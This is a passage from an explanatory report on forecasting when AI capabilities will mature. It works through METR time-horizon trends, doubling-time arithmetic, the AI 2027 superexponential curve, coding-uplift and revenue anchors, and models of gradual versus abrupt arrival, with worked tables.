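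The new tasks also included some that require judgement, and AI did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Forecasters therefore can't simply use the software trend to project AI's judgement.

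### From a doubling time to a date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster first counts the doublings between the present level and the target. Hobbs and colleagues stop their projections at 43,830 minutes, or one month. Going from 137 minutes to 43,830 is a 320-fold increase, or about 8.3 doublings.

If every doubling takes the same time, the forecaster multiplies that time by the number of doublings. If the pace changes steadily, she adds up a series in which each doubling takes r times as long as the one before:

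time for n doublings = D + Dr + Dr² + … = D(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

Here D is the length of the first doubling. When r is 1, the fraction is undefined and the sum is nD. When r is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and growth is superexponential. For example, if the first doubling takes 7 months and r is 0.9, the next two take 6.3 and 5.7 months, so three doublings take about 19 months instead of 21.

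Hobbs and colleagues use three values of r for three of their four classes of scenario, while in the fourth the horizon stops growing after one more doubling. For software, counting from GPT-5's release, the three give very different dates:

| Assumption | r | Months to reach 43,830 minutes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 0.9 | 41 | January 2029 |
| The pace stays the same | 1 | 58 | June 2030 |
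| Each doubling takes 30% more time | 1.3 | 184 | December 2040 |

The wording of an assumption can affect the forecast. Hobbs and colleagues write that the doubling time "will slow by 30%" with each doubling. In the table, this means that each doubling lasts 30% longer than the one before. If it meant that the rate of progress fell by 30%, each doubling would last 43% longer, and the one-month mark would be about 301 months away.

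The 10% curve has a stranger property. As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time can never exceed D/(1 − r), which here is 70 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in June 2031. Solving the formula for the horizon after t months gives:

horizon = 137 minutes × (1 − t/70)^(−6.58)

The projected horizon is about 95 years after 60 months and about 360 million years after 69 months. Hobbs and colleagues avoid these absurd values by ending their charts at a horizon of one month, because they assume the time horizon stops being a useful indicator beyond that point.

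They also call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and report when their fastest scenario would arrive under other values. It arrives in 2027 if each doubling is 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if 3% faster, and in 2037 if the pace never changes. All three dates are consistent with about 20 doublings, a millionfold increase in the horizon, which is far beyond the one-month ceiling. The ten-year spread comes entirely from the assumed value of r.

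The OECD also counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which is an average calendar month including nights and weekends, but METR measures tasks by the hours people spend working on them. A 40-hour week comes to about 10,400 minutes a month, so the OECD's ceiling represents more than four months of full-time work. Using a working month instead shortens the steady projection from 58 months to 44, the accelerating one from 41 to 34, and the slowing one from 184 to 97. The confusion over GPT-5's score matters less, since starting from 217 minutes would shorten the steady projection by less than five months.

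The original seven-month doubling time already looks too slow. For fifteen months after GPT-5's release, the OECD's steady curve projects a horizon of about 10 hours and its accelerating curve about 11, but METR found a horizon of about a working week. Some of the difference arises because METR changed its tasks, but starting from GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes raises the accelerating curve's projection only to about 17 hours. If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month in mid-2027 and the OECD's ceiling in early 2028.

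By the same arithmetic, a fast trend can make up for a low starting point. Computer use needs 14.6 doublings to reach the OECD's ceiling and software needs 8.3, but the doublings for computer use are so much shorter that, at a steady pace, both would reach the ceiling in about 58 months. Driving would take almost 15 years.

The computer-use projection implies a horizon of about 14 minutes after a year. The 2026 results on OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 are consistent with that, but they are also consistent with a horizon of 5 or 30 minutes.

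### Errors in the trend

An error in today's horizon usually matters less than an error in the doubling time, because it shifts the projected date only once, while an error in the doubling time adds up with every doubling. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the projected date by a little over four months at the latest pace.

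ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which would bias the estimated doubling time. Those professionals would have finished faster than average, making long tasks look shorter than they are and AI's progress look slower than it is.

Another problem with treating every doubling as an equal step is that doubling a task's length does not always make it much harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

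AI crossed this easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour. Doubling times that METR measured from 2023 or 2024 onwards may therefore be too short for longer tasks. But the horizon has since grown from a few hours to about a week, so the easy stretch can't explain all of the recent rapid growth.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how quickly a projection can go out of date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent growth looked faster, so in January she put her median at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The November figure of about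 a working week is near the top of her range.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. METR had few long tasks at the time, and had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. With so little data, choices in the analysis also matter more. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting a mistake in the curve-fitting had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

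A more basic objection is that even a perfectly measured trend may not describe ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models of September 2026, Naam estimates 26.7 hours from the extrapolation and about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data.

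Some of the gap in Naam's comparison may come from his method, because he had to convert scores on a general index of AI capability into METR horizons. Some may also arise because employees give AI tasks that are badly specified or that nobody could complete. But a joinery's owner would do that too, so these failures matter to anyone forecasting when AI will be useful in practice.

If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would trail the benchmark by about five doublings, or 18 months at the latest pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If he is right, the delay would be longer for more distant milestones, and a forecaster would need a separate doubling time for real work. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish one.

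### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

The forecast behind AI 2027 relied partly on a method called time-horizon extension. Its target was a superhuman coder, an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The main forecasters for this part were Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who proceeded as follows:

1. They started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of about 4.5 months.
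2. Each chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland 10 years.
3. They projected the horizon forward until it reached that level. Each gave about a 40% chance to exponential growth and about 40% to a superexponential curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last.
4. They added a few months for the AI to become cheap enough, then shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research.

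A computer repeated the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produced a range of dates.

The choice of curve greatly affects how much the required horizon in step 2 matters. If a working year is 2,000 hours, Lifland's required horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. With exponential growth, the projection in step 3 reaches Jurkovic's level in 45 months and Lifland's in 73, a gap of 28 months. With the superexponential curve, it reaches them in 29 and 37 months, a gap of only eight. The gap is smaller because the superexponential curve becomes infinite after 45 months, so it reaches any target before then.

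Critics of the method objected that the curve makes the starting point almost irrelevant too. A forecaster could start from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the horizon would still become infinite in the same month. When someone made this change in the published simulation, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. A forecast of AI progress should depend more on how good AI is today.

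METR had compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which, like the superexponential curve, rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it had seen no slowdown and the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential. The data therefore didn't require superexponential growth, and the case for it had to rest mainly on arguments about the future.

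One such argument was that long tasks require few skills that shorter ones don't. The forecasters suggested that going from week-long tasks to year-long ones might be about twice as easy as going from hour-long tasks to week-long ones. This may be true of people who already know how to run a project, but AI has far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of short tasks, which could make the later doublings harder.

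The forecasters also pointed out that progress had sped up, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months in 2024–2025. But with so few data points, continuing acceleration would look the same as a single change to a faster exponential or a temporary boost from new training methods.

The best argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI able to do any job a person can would not start to fail at any task length. Its time horizon would be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. This is a good reason to expect growth to become faster than exponential eventually, but not to think that it already has or that each doubling should be 10% faster than the last.

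Lifland accepted some of the criticism but still disagreed with the critics about the method as a whole. He agreed to remove another argument, that companies were releasing models sooner after training, because it supported the opposite conclusion if anything. In a June 2025 update, he also allowed for uncertainty about the speed-up, which the original simulation had fixed at exactly 10%. The infinite horizon is less of a problem than it looks, because the forecast uses the curve only until AI reaches the required level and then switches to another method. However, the choice of 10% still has little support.

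Early results were evidence against the superexponential curve in AI 2027. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the curve reached 4 hours at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a 50% horizon of a little over 5 hours. If its 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, as Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models, it was about an hour. A superexponential curve with a slower start could still fit these results.

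### Coding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, at first used time horizons in its newer model too, to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. In August 2026 it added two other measures. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They add that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

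The required horizon was a rough estimate. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays at four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It uses each measure as an anchor, a way of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder will require.

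The anchor its makers prefer is **coding uplift**, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. In a simplified version of the method, the gain doubles at a steady pace:

months until an Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift required − 1)/(uplift now − 1)]

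Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in an experiment, but considered this too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Employees' estimates in an April 2026 Anthropic survey averaged 4, which may be too high. With Kokotajlo's other figures unchanged, the Automated Coder would be 33 months away if the uplift is now 1.2, and 13 months away if it is 4.

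The doubling time comes largely from the same kind of survey. Anthropic employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because the period ended with Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually large advance. They argue that exaggeration by employees would distort the trend only if it had been getting worse. Kokotajlo still chose 5 months, partly out of respect for other researchers who thought progress was slower.

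METR has begun to measure such gains without relying on people's impressions. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The result shows how much more Fable 5 helped than Opus 4.6 on this one task, but not how much either helped compared with working without AI.

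The data on coding uplift are poor, but projections of it depend less on the exact target than projections of time horizons do. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the figure in the full AI Futures Model, adds only about three and a half months to the simple projection. By contrast, the time horizons that Lifland and Jurkovic once required were more than six doublings apart. The projected date also depends less on whether growth is superexponential, because the required uplift is only a few doublings away.

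The second new anchor is **revenue**. Companies measure their revenue more carefully than employees estimate their own speed, and customers have a reason not to pay for AI that doesn't help them. The AI Futures Project reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold each year, doubling every 3.6 months, and had reached the $10 billion range. If a forecaster thought that a company with an Automated Coder would earn $500 billion a year, then at that rate she would expect the Automated Coder about 20 months after revenue reached $10 billion.

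The $500 billion figure is only an illustration, and the right figure is hard to choose. Revenue can grow because more customers discover an existing product, or stall because a company lacks the chips to serve them. A company may also use its best AI internally before selling it. Tenfold annual growth can't last long, since three more years of it would take revenue from $10 billion to $10 trillion, more than the annual output of any country except the United States and China.

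All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts, because the same people chose the inputs and could see when one result differed from the others. By November, after a METR report on faster progress at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had also extrapolated AI's research taste and employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their research (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). These measures are closer to the capability itself than the length of a software task is, at least for judgement.

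## Gradual and abrupt maturation

Extrapolation works best when a capability improves visibly for years before it reaches the milestone, but some capabilities seem to arrive all at once. An AI might fail every test of keeping the joinery's books until 2029, then keep them for all of 2030. Perhaps the tests gave no credit for partial success, or small errors ruined a long job. Perhaps the AI lacked just one of the abilities it needed, or had to wait for a discovery. Forecasters need a different model for each of these causes, and some causes give much more warning than others.

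### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that improve suddenly as models get larger. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Small versions of GPT-3, for example, got almost no three-digit sums right, but accuracy rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters. If many abilities behaved like this, tests of today's models would give little warning of what the next ones could do.

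Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will score 6%, rising to 24% at 70% per digit and 66% at 90%.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic became smooth when its answers were scored by how far they were from the right ones. Image-processing networks also appeared to gain sudden abilities when they were scored more harshly.

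Later research found that scoring explains many but not all of the jumps. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that rewarded partial progress. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* followed five training runs and found that a model's ability to predict a particular word often changes suddenly, and similarly across runs. A smooth average across words can therefore hide many small jumps.

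Where scoring makes progress look abrupt, a forecaster should project the partial score and then work out what it implies for the strict one. In the example above, a forecaster could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating accuracy per digit, but would have seen very little until late by looking only at whole answers. The strict score may still be the one that matters, since the joinery can't use a tax return in which only most of the digits are right.

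### Small errors in long jobs

Suppose that closing a joinery's accounts for the year takes 200 steps, that a single wrong step spoils the result, and that errors are independent. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the whole job correctly 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 82% of the time. An increase of less than one percentage point in reliability per step has taken the AI from useless to fairly useful.

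If the error rate per step started at 4% in 2026 and halved every year, the owner would see this:

| Year | Errors per step | Chance of completing all 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 0.03% |
| 2027 | 2% | 2% |
| 2028 | 1% | 13% |
| 2029 | 0.5% | 37% |
| 2030 | 0.25% | 61% |
| 2031 | 0.125% | 78% |

The mathematics is the same as for the four-digit sum, but here the jump is a real change in what the AI can be used for. A forecaster models the jump by projecting the error rate per step.

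Few jobs divide neatly into steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the time a person would need instead. He proposed that an AI runs the same risk of failing in each minute of that time:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the AI's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. The AI has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long as its half-life, and a 12.5% chance of completing one three times as long. Ord found that this model fitted METR's data reasonably well.

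In February 2026 he gave up the constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton added a second number, k, which sets how the risk changes as a task gets longer:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With these values, the formula gives the following chances of success.

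| Length of task | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons gives a rough check on these models. The 80% horizon should be about 3 times shorter than the 50% horizon if the risk is constant, and about 6.6 times shorter if k is 0.6. Kwa and colleagues found that it was 4 to 6 times shorter, which is between the two predictions.

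If errors compound, the value of k also determines how abruptly an AI would mature. Suppose the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. With a constant risk, the AI's success rate on a job of fixed length would go from 10% to 90% in about 4.5 doublings, or 16 months. With a k of 0.6, it would take about 7.4 doublings, or 27 months. An owner who tried the AI once and then again two years later would see a jump in either case.

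Dependable use needs much more than 90% reliability, and at higher levels the models' estimates differ widely. For an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes with a constant risk and about 2 minutes with a k of 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord reports that it gives 99% horizons 20 times as long. He slightly prefers Hamilton's because he finds it more plausible in principle, but he considers horizons at this level of reliability deeply uncertain.

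It isn't clear why the risk falls. Agents may get better at catching their mistakes as they go. Or METR's tasks may be a mixture of ones an AI can nearly always do and ones it can hardly ever do, which would flatten the curve even if agents never corrected an error. The distinction matters because Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect growth in the time horizon to become superexponential once AI learns to plan and correct its own errors. Such a change might show up as k falling towards the human value. So far k has hardly moved as models have improved, and the gains have come from a lower risk throughout the task.

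Compounding errors can also make adoption abrupt. *Agent economics*, a forum post based on Ord's original model, notes that the cost of each success rises exponentially with task length, because the agent needs more attempts, while the cost of a human worker rises only in proportion. If failures are free to detect and each attempt costs a tenth as much as a person doing the job, the AI is cheaper for any job up to 3.3 times its half-life. Cutting the AI's price by another factor of ten only doubles that limit, while making its half-life ten times as long raises the limit tenfold. The post concludes that price cuts do little to extend the limit. This conclusion is less convincing if k is 0.6, because the limit would then start at 7.4 times the 50% horizon and the same price cut would triple it.

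### One missing ability

Suppose the joinery's AI needs four capabilities, each of which has some chance of being good enough for a given year, and the AI fails if any one of them falls short. If the chance is 10% for learning from experience and 95% for each of the other three, the AI will keep the books successfully 9% of the time. Raising learning from experience to 90% would increase the success rate to 77%. Raising the other three to 100% instead would increase it only to 10%.

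A forecaster models a job that requires several capabilities by giving each capability its own timeline and treating the job as out of reach until the last capability matures. The others may have been improving for years without any visible effect on the job, so their progress becomes useful all at once. This can make the final improvement look much larger than it was.

Judgement could plausibly be the last key capability to mature. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the approaches that score well. Newsroom America notes that this works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

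Testers can find out whether an ability is the only one missing by supplying it themselves. For example, a human accountant could answer the joinery AI's questions about repairs and improvements while the AI did everything else. If the AI then kept the books successfully, judgement would be the only ability it lacked. If it still failed, better judgement alone would not produce a jump in performance.

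The model assumes that strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another, which may be too strict. A firm could have a bookkeeper check the accounts for an hour each month, or give the AI only the work that needs little judgement. Such arrangements let a capability spread gradually even if full independence arrives suddenly.

### Waiting for a discovery

Some capabilities may need a method that nobody has found yet. A trend is then of little use, because the capability may show no progress at all until the discovery. Forecasters can instead assume a constant hazard, meaning that the discovery is equally likely at every moment until it happens:

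chance of discovery within t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

Here λ is the hazard rate. At a constant rate of 0.1 a year, the chance that the capability matures is 9.5% within one year, 39% within five and 63% within ten. The median time to maturity is 0.693/λ, or about 6.9 years.

A constant hazard is memoryless, so if five years pass without the discovery, the median is still 6.9 years away, whereas under a steady trend the date would be five years closer. But a forecaster should usually be unsure about λ, and in that case years without a discovery are evidence that the rate is low. Suppose she thinks that rates of 0.3 and 0.05 are equally likely. After five years without a discovery, the higher rate is only 22% likely, and her average estimate of the rate has fallen from 0.175 to about 0.11.

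The rate is hard to justify. A forecaster could count past discoveries of similar importance and divide by the number of years, but people disagree about which discoveries are comparable. More researchers, more computing power, and AI that does research might also raise the rate over time.

Forecasters who don't know whether a capability needs a discovery can mix the two models:

chance by year t = w × G(t) + (1 − w) × (1 − e^(−λt))

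Here w is the probability that gradual improvement will be enough, and G(t) is the chance that it will have reached the milestone by year t. For example, suppose the milestone is "After a year, the AI has improved as much as a new bookkeeper would", and a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives a 60% chance that gradual improvement will get there. If it does, she expects the milestone at the end of 2030, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Otherwise the milestone requires a discovery, with a hazard rate of 0.1.

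| By the end of | Gradual path alone | Discovery path alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| 2030 | 50% | 33% | 43% |
| 2032 | 91% | 45% | 73% |
| 2036 | Over 99% | 63% | 85% |
| 2046 | Over 99% | 86% | 95% |

The median of the mixture is in 2031, but the probability of arrival doesn't reach 90% until late 2040. The discovery path also supplies more than half of the chance of arrival by the end of 2028. If the milestone still hadn't arrived after eight years, at the end of 2034, the forecaster would be almost certain that it needed a discovery, and her median would have moved from 2031 to 2041.

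The hazard model gives the date of the discovery. Turning a new method into a dependable product takes time, so a forecaster should add a delay to get the date of maturation.

### The dispute over learning from experience

People who follow AI closely disagree about whether learning from experience needs a discovery of this kind. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that it was a major ability that language models still lacked. He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get them to help produce his podcast. They were often competent at first but didn't improve as a human employee would. He compared the usual remedy, writing better instructions, to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and leaving notes for the next.

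Patel gave two dates at which he would take an even bet, which makes them medians, and he described his uncertainty as very wide. He chose 2028 for an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing receipts and emailing people for missing invoices. He chose 2032 for an AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work. If he had based the 2032 date on a constant hazard with a median seven years away, and nothing had been discovered since, the median would now be late 2033.

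Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took a similar view in an interview with Patel in October 2025. He listed continual learning and skill at using computers among the things that AI agents lacked, and thought it would take about a decade to work through them all.

Both men have since described the change in ways that make it look more gradual. In December 2025, Patel wrote that he expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He compared continual learning to learning from examples in the context, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and has been improving since. His range of 2030 to 2035 still includes his original date.

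Karpathy reported in January 2026 that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself in November to leaving about 80% to AI agents in December. No AI had started learning from experience in those weeks. His account suggests that one capability can become useful quite suddenly while another, supposedly essential, is still missing.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for the gradual view when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He thought continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training already gives a model much of what people learn on the job, and a context of a million tokens can hold as much as a person would read in days or weeks. On this view, longer contexts, better notes and frequent retraining will each narrow the remaining gap between models and people who learn on the job.

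The growth in time horizons gives the gradual view some support. *Agent economics* treats a breakthrough in continual learning as necessary for longer half-lives, and notes that some people think it is 5 to 20 years away. But METR's measured horizon has grown from minutes to about a working week without such a breakthrough, although METR's tasks leave out much of what an employee learns in the first year.

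The two views imply different results for an AI that keeps one firm's books for a year. If notes and long contexts are enough, the AI should make fewer errors in month twelve than in month one, and each new model should widen that gap. If learning needs a discovery, the AI should improve for a few weeks as it records the obvious facts and then level off, and newer models should level off in much the same way. Testers would recognize a discovery if an AI kept its new skills after they took its notes away. An intermediate result, like the OECD's "Forgetful AI", is also possible.

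### Breaks in the trend

AI progress has sped up measurably at least once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. The best description was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

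The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three consist mainly of coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so progress in a capability such as judgement may not have sped up.

The date of the break is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024 for the ECI, where progress accelerated by 90%, and in October 2024 for METR's time horizon, where it accelerated by 40%. According to *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, the faster trend began in February or March 2024, some months before the release of the first reasoning model, o1-preview. One commenter suggests that companies were already using reinforcement learning in less visible ways.

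A forecaster needs to know whether such a break was a one-time jump or a change of pace. If a milestone is 60 months away at the old pace, a jump worth six months of progress leaves 54 months to go, while a doubling of the pace leaves 30.

Gradual and abrupt maturation are hard to separate in recent data from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for the speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8, and that other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained much of the speed-up. dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the data also fit a jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

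nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, each only once. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, neither company should expect a second doubling from the same source.

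The most striking recent break is in pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this loss is a key measure of AI progress, and published OpenAI's figures on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right fragment rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

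In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026), Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

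The steep fall has several possible explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the fall comes from a backlog of research and should slow when the backlog runs out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects the fall is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but acknowledges that OpenAI used only a small sample of text.

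Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up when the break in loss occurred. Earlier, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models became far more capable even though, as Mowshowitz notes, its pretraining barely improved. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

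*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss misses these gains because it describes a model before reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among reasoning models anyone can download, ECI scores rose 52% as fast for models with the same loss as for the best models overall. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, and using it better could raise a model's score without changing its loss.

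A fairly smooth trend in capability may therefore be the sum of several bursts, with pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning each taking over as another slows. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) models base ability and reasoning separately in this way. It attributes recent growth that looks exponential to the addition of reasoning to existing models, and fits METR's data with an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens. The paper acknowledges that the data alone can't rule out an exponential.

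*METR time horizons now 10x year* makes the more easily checked prediction that growth in the time horizon will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing spending and can no longer expand so quickly. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR's doubling time of 3.6 months still implied tenfold growth a year. If that pace holds through 2027, the explanation based on reinforcement learning will look much weaker.

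### What forecasters can watch for

The four explanations for abrupt arrival imply different observations, both before the jump and when it happens.

| Cause of the jump | Before it | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | Partial scores rise steadily while pass rates stay near zero | Pass rates jump, but partial scores keep their old pace |
| Compounding errors | Errors per step fall steadily, and AI masters short jobs first | Success spreads from shorter jobs to longer ones |
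| One missing ability | AI succeeds if a person supplies that ability | Many different jobs that need the ability become possible together |
| A discovery | The ability barely improves, even in larger models | Gains follow one new method, and other companies make them after copying it |

The causes can overlap. For example, a discovery could supply the last missing ability, but compounding errors could then delay its use in long jobs for another year or two.

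OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Falling to that range from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the 2026 pace and about three years at the earlier pace. Outsiders will soon be able to see which pace was the better guide, and therefore how much warning forecasters can expect. It will be much harder for them to predict what those capabilities will be. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

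Frequent testing helps with every cause except a discovery. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect discontinuities instead of only extrapolating trends, and warn that annual assessments may be too slow. A capability that went from 10% to 90% success in 16 months could get only one annual test during that rise, but it would get at least five quarterly tests.

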